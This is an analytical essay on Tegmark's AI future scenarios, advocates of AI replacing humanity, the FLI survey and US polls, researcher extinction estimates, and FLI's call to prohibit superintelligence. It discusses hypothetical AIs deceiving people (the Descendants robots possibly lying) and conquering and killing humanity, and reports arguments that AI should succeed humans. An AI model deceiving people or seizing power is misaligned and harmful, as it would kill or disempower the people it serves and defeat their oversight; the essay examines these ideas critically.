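Even if the robots were lying, the scenarios would differ in more than how the last generation felt, because the conquerors kill eight billion people who want to live and the descendants kill nobody. Eight billion is less than one ten-millionth of 10¹⁷ possible future lives, so the killing barely affects a comparison over billions of years. That seems a good reason not to rely on such a comparison alone.

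The scenarios also differ in consent, though less clearly than Descendants suggests. Nobody agrees to be conquered, whereas people in Descendants accept their robotic children willingly. But the global one-child policy in Descendants also applies to those who object. If birthrates fell without it, extinction would be closer to a choice. Even then, people who chose to have no children of their own because they trusted the robots would not have given informed consent if the robots were deceiving them.

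If failing to create people harms nobody, a sincere and voluntary version of Descendants might have no victims. On Parfit's view, it could still be almost as great a loss as Conquerors, unless the AIs' own lives or achievements made up for it.

### People who welcome AI successors

Some prominent people in technology already want machines to inherit the future. In chapter 1, Tegmark recounts an argument between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk at a party in Napa Valley in July 2015. Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome is almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free. He also thought life would have to be digital to spread through the galaxy. Musk kept asking how Page could be so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk "specieist"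 for treating some forms of life as inferior just because they were made of silicon.

Earlier that evening, Page had called whether machines would be conscious a red herring. For Tegmark, the answer could make the difference between a flourishing universe and a wasted one. Page's charge of prejudice is also much stronger if the machines have experiences, because it is hard to see how anyone could wrong a machine that had none.

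Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the Turing Award in 2025, defends a similar position. In an interview that September with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AIs or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably take over from people, for four reasons: no single authority runs the world, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

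The argument is about what will happen, and Sutton accepts that the results could be good or bad. He still encourages people to be proud, because he sees the move from life that copies itself to designed intelligence as one of the great stages of the universe. He says people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring or to be horrified by them. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he similarly recommends embracing AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

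Patel accepted all four steps but did not find them comforting. He pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them just because they were family. He suggested giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said that people still manage to teach their children honesty. Sutton added that any change should be voluntary. This condition rules out Conquerors and any version of Descendants with a compulsory one-child policy.

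Sutton sounded less protective in a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He asked whether parents would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". He may be right, but people who object to being killed usually have reasons unrelated to their DNA.

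Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium for discussing this view. Its subject was how to build a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Samuel reports that when Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that he wanted AI to remain a tool, the organizer, Dan Faggella, called him brave and told him that most people in the room disagreed. Shapiro (2026) writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella believes humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once held this view and now rejects it, but still finds the arguments compelling, partly because nothing in science requires humans to stay ahead of machines. That point supports a prediction that machines will surpass people, but it doesn't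 establish that people have a duty to make way for them.

The critical essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the view appeals to people because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and it is a relief to see human replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This might explain why the view spreads, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label is too narrow, because many people who reject it still want "posthumans" to replace our species, provided that these are transformed versions of themselves. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) gives the example of the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated at length when an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel eventually said that it should, then added that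 he wants technology to transform people radically. Such a transformation is closer to the cyborgs and uploads in Tegmark's utopias than to Conquerors.

Even Musk may have moved toward Page's side. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humans, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. The metaphor suggests that humanity's job is to get something more important running, but it leaves open what should happen to people afterward.

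Other people in AI expect machines to take control without replacing anyone. An employee of a large AI lab told Ruxandra Teslo (*Handing over humanity*, 2026) that once superintelligence exists, he sees no alternative to an AI, ideally a benevolent one, ruling over humanity. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome but was much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

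## What the Future of Life Institute survey asked and what it can show

At the end of chapter 5, Tegmark asks readers which scenarios appeal to them and which they would try hard to avoid, and he invites them to answer on a companion website. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) posted the survey results for the first 14,866 participants on its own site, on a page dated August 15, 2017. FLI said it would update the results regularly, so the count may be from after that date.

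### The questions

FLI first asked people when, if ever, AI will outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, and whether that will be a good thing. It then asked most of the questions that open chapter 5, including those about superintelligence and control. Finally, it asked which of the twelve scenarios they preferred.

In one question, FLI asked whether people would want their own AI helper to be conscious, whereas Tegmark asks in the book whether AIs in general should be conscious. Someone might well prefer an unconscious helper, since it can't suffer from overwork, and still be appalled by the thought of unconscious machines inheriting the galaxy.

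The questions written out on the page also omit whether humans should still exist, which matters a great deal for Conquerors. The answers about superintelligence and control can't settle this, because a person who wanted superintelligence to exist and machines to be in charge might have had the Benevolent Dictator scenario in mind. Only the choice among the twelve scenarios distinguishes that person from someone who would accept human extinction.

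### Results without percentages

FLI published the results as charts, and the text of its page contains no percentages. Kumar (2017), in *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter*, encouraged subscribers to take the survey but gave no results. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018) also gives no results and mentions only that the survey "drew over 50,000 people" that year. That may be a count of visitors rather than completed surveys, because it appears in a passage about website traffic.

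The share of people who chose Conquerors is therefore unavailable, and so is a reliable ranking of the other scenarios. SuperSummary's study guide *Chapter 5 Summary & Analysis* describes Egalitarian Utopia as the most popular choice in a poll Tegmark conducted. It gives no figures and doesn't identify the poll, so the guide is weak evidence about FLI's results.

Even an exact percentage for Conquerors would be hard to interpret. If one percent of the 14,866 respondents chose it, some of those roughly 150 people might sincerely think that humanity deserves to die out, some might expect the AIs to build something magnificent, and some might be joking. A figure near zero would show little more than that people don't want to be killed. It would be more informative to know how many people consider Conquerors the worst of the twelve scenarios, or whether they would accept the surveillance state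 of 1984 to avoid it, but a list of favorites doesn't show either.

### Who answered, and what they had read

The survey was opt-in, so its 14,866 respondents were people who chose to take part. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 points for a random sample of 2,000. But the margin of error covers only chance variation in who gets sampled. People who buy a book about superintelligence or subscribe to FLI's newsletter probably differ from people who do neither, and adding another 50,000 volunteers of the same kind would not correct for that.

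Respondents didn't have to read the book to take the survey. Diana (2018) came across FLI while reading the book and then, in *Find out where you Stand on Artificial Intelligence*, sent his blog's readers to the survey. FLI offered its results page in Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Russian, so there is no reason to treat the respondents as a sample of Americans.

Other opt-in polls have the same weakness. Adrien's *Will AI surpass us?* reports one by the science news site Live Science in which nearly half of respondents wanted to stop AI development now and only 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. Readers worried about AI may have been more likely to respond.

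People who hadn't read chapter 5 could consult Conn's one-line summaries for FLI, but these leave out some of the most important details. The summary of Reversion mentions a return to a simple society "in the style of the Amish" but not the engineered pandemic that comes first. The summary of Descendants compares the AIs to children who make their parents proud, but omits the compulsory one-child policy and the possibility that the AIs are lying. The summary of Conquerors loses much less, because it still makes clear that the AI gets rid of everyone.

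Tegmark also heard from a smaller and better-informed group, his friends and colleagues. He writes that they reached no consensus on the scenarios and agreed only that the choices were subtler than they first seemed. Those who liked a scenario usually found something in it that bothered them. This group is even less representative than the survey's respondents, but their reservations suggest that people who choose a scenario from a list of summaries might change their minds after looking at it more closely.

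### What national polls found

The closest poll in time with a proper sample is from June 2018, when the polling firm YouGov surveyed a nationally representative group of Americans for the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then part of the University of Oxford. One part of the survey, *High-level machine intelligence*, covered machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, which is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. About 31% supported developing such machines and 27% opposed it, while most of the rest had no view either way. Asked about the likely effects, 12% chose the most pessimistic answer, "extremely bad", which the question linked to possible human extinction.

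The Future of Life Institute commissioned a national poll of 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should ever develop it, while just 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Respondents were only slightly less wary of expert-level AI, which 17% never wanted and another 40% wanted halted until developers could show it was safe.

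The pollsters also asked people to rate reasons for not developing advanced AI. Human extinction was among the highest rated, along with people becoming enfeebled and power becoming concentrated in a few hands. In a YouGov poll from March 2025, which FLI cites, 37% of adults were concerned that AI could end the human race. This figure isn't comparable with the 12% from 2018 because the two polls asked different things, and a person can be concerned about an outcome without expecting it.

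FLI campaigns on this subject, so its choice of questions deserves some scrutiny. Respondents first read short descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI, and the pollsters asked about benefits as well as risks. But few people would reject the condition "until proven safe and controllable" for any technology, and it doesn't specify who would judge the proof. FLI says the poll is, to its knowledge, the first large public survey specifically about AGI and superintelligence. The Oxford survey had covered much of the same ground on AGI seven years earlier, though not on superintelligence. FLI encourages independent researchers to run more surveys.

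These polls are much better evidence of public opinion than the 2017 survey, at least for the United States, but they don't show which of the twelve futures people would choose. The 64% could include both people who want a benevolent superintelligence once it is safe and people who would be happy never to see one.

### How likely researchers think extinction is

Preferring a scenario is different from expecting it, so someone could choose Egalitarian Utopia in FLI's survey while believing the world was heading toward Conquerors.

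The largest set of expert estimates comes from an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. One group estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. A second group considered the same outcome only where it resulted from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. A third group considered only the next 100 years, and their median was 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

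The first two medians are in the wrong order, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But the change of wording apparently shifted the answers as much as a doubling of the risk would have, which suggests that many researchers don't hold precise views on the matter. They are experts in building AI, not in forecasting, and their answers are better read as a sign of widespread unease than as a measurement of the risk.

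These estimates also cover outcomes other than Conquerors. Permanent disempowerment would include Zookeeper, in which the AI keeps some people alive, and perhaps Benevolent Dictator, depending on how severe one considers the loss of self-government. The first question would also cover people using AI to wipe one another out. A researcher's probability for Conquerors should therefore be lower than their answer to that question, though the survey doesn't show by how much.

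### From a survey to a prohibition

In 2017 Tegmark presented preventing superintelligence as an option with a terrible drawback. In his discussion of the 1984 scenario, he writes that the only viable way to get people to give up technology broadly is to enforce it through a global totalitarian state. He notes that Ray Kurzweil and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had concluded the same. He argues that if some groups give up a powerful technology and others don't, those that keep it gain wealth and power until they can take over. His example is Britain's defeat of China in the First Opium War. The Chinese had invented gunpowder, but Europeans had developed firearms more aggressively.

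FLI has since campaigned to stop the most advanced AI. In March 2023 it published an open letter that asked all AI labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter urged governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly, but the labs did not pause.

In October 2025 FLI released a shorter and more demanding statement. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

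The second condition gives opinion polls a role in the argument that they didn't have in 2017. When the statement came out, Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible from 100%. The figure is fair as a claim about a race, but it doesn't mean that 95% favor a prohibition. The figure closest to the statement's position is 64%, which leaves about 31% who chose neither the fastest option nor a halt. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that FLI had asked "humanity" and found that people considered the companies' course unacceptable, but the poll covered only the United States.

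### Does the 1984 argument still apply?

Supporters of the statement disagree about whether to call it a ban. Tegmark said experts want to ban superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures.

Tegmark later defended the proposal in a debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball, hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Shapira took the motion almost word for word from FLI's statement. According to *SHOULD WE BAN ARTIFICIAL SUPERINTELLIGENCE?*, an unsigned account of the debate, Tegmark compared his position to the rules for medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Companies must show that these are safe before selling or running them, and nobody regards that as giving up technology or thinks it requires a totalitarian state.

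This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he has contradicted himself. His claim in 2017 was about *broad* relinquishment, and FLI supports AI tools for medicine, energy and education. FLI was also campaigning for narrow bans the year the book came out, backing the United Nations treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons and calling for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets.

But the economic argument can still apply to a narrow ban, since the state in the 1984 scenario also bans only certain kinds of AI research. The nuclear treaty is a warning, because 122 countries voted for it but no country with nuclear weapons joined. Superintelligence could be worth more to whoever builds it than firearms were to Britain, so the temptation to break a ban might be stronger than for any earlier technology.

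The possibility of Conquerors weakens that temptation, because the winner of the race would die with everyone else. Suppose a government values a future without superintelligence at 1, a future with a safe one at V, and extinction at 0. If p is the chance of extinction, building now has an expected value of (1 − p)V, which is more than 1 whenever p is less than 1 − 1/V. A government that expected safe superintelligence to double the value of the future would accept any risk below 50%. If it put the risk at 10%, the researchers' median, it would go ahead for any improvement above about 11%. A ban that relied on self-interest would therefore need governments to be much more worried than the typical researcher was in 2023, or to believe that waiting would make superintelligence safer. The belief that waiting helps is easier to defend, and FLI's statement, unlike the 1984 regime, allows for an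 end to the ban.

Governments would also need some assurance that their rivals were holding back. A few Chinese experts support the statement. At an event with Senator Bernie Sanders, which Pekingnology transcribed, the AI researcher Zeng Yi described the statement as a joint effort by colleagues including himself, the policy scholar Xue Lan and "Max", presumably Tegmark. The idea therefore has some appeal in China too, but these experts' support doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

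The resources needed to build a superintelligence would probably determine how intrusive enforcement of the ban has to be. If it takes enormous data centers, inspectors could watch a few sites and leave everyone else alone, much as they do with nuclear reactors. If better software eventually let a small group do it on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch far more people, and the ban would begin to resemble the surveillance state Tegmark described in 2017.
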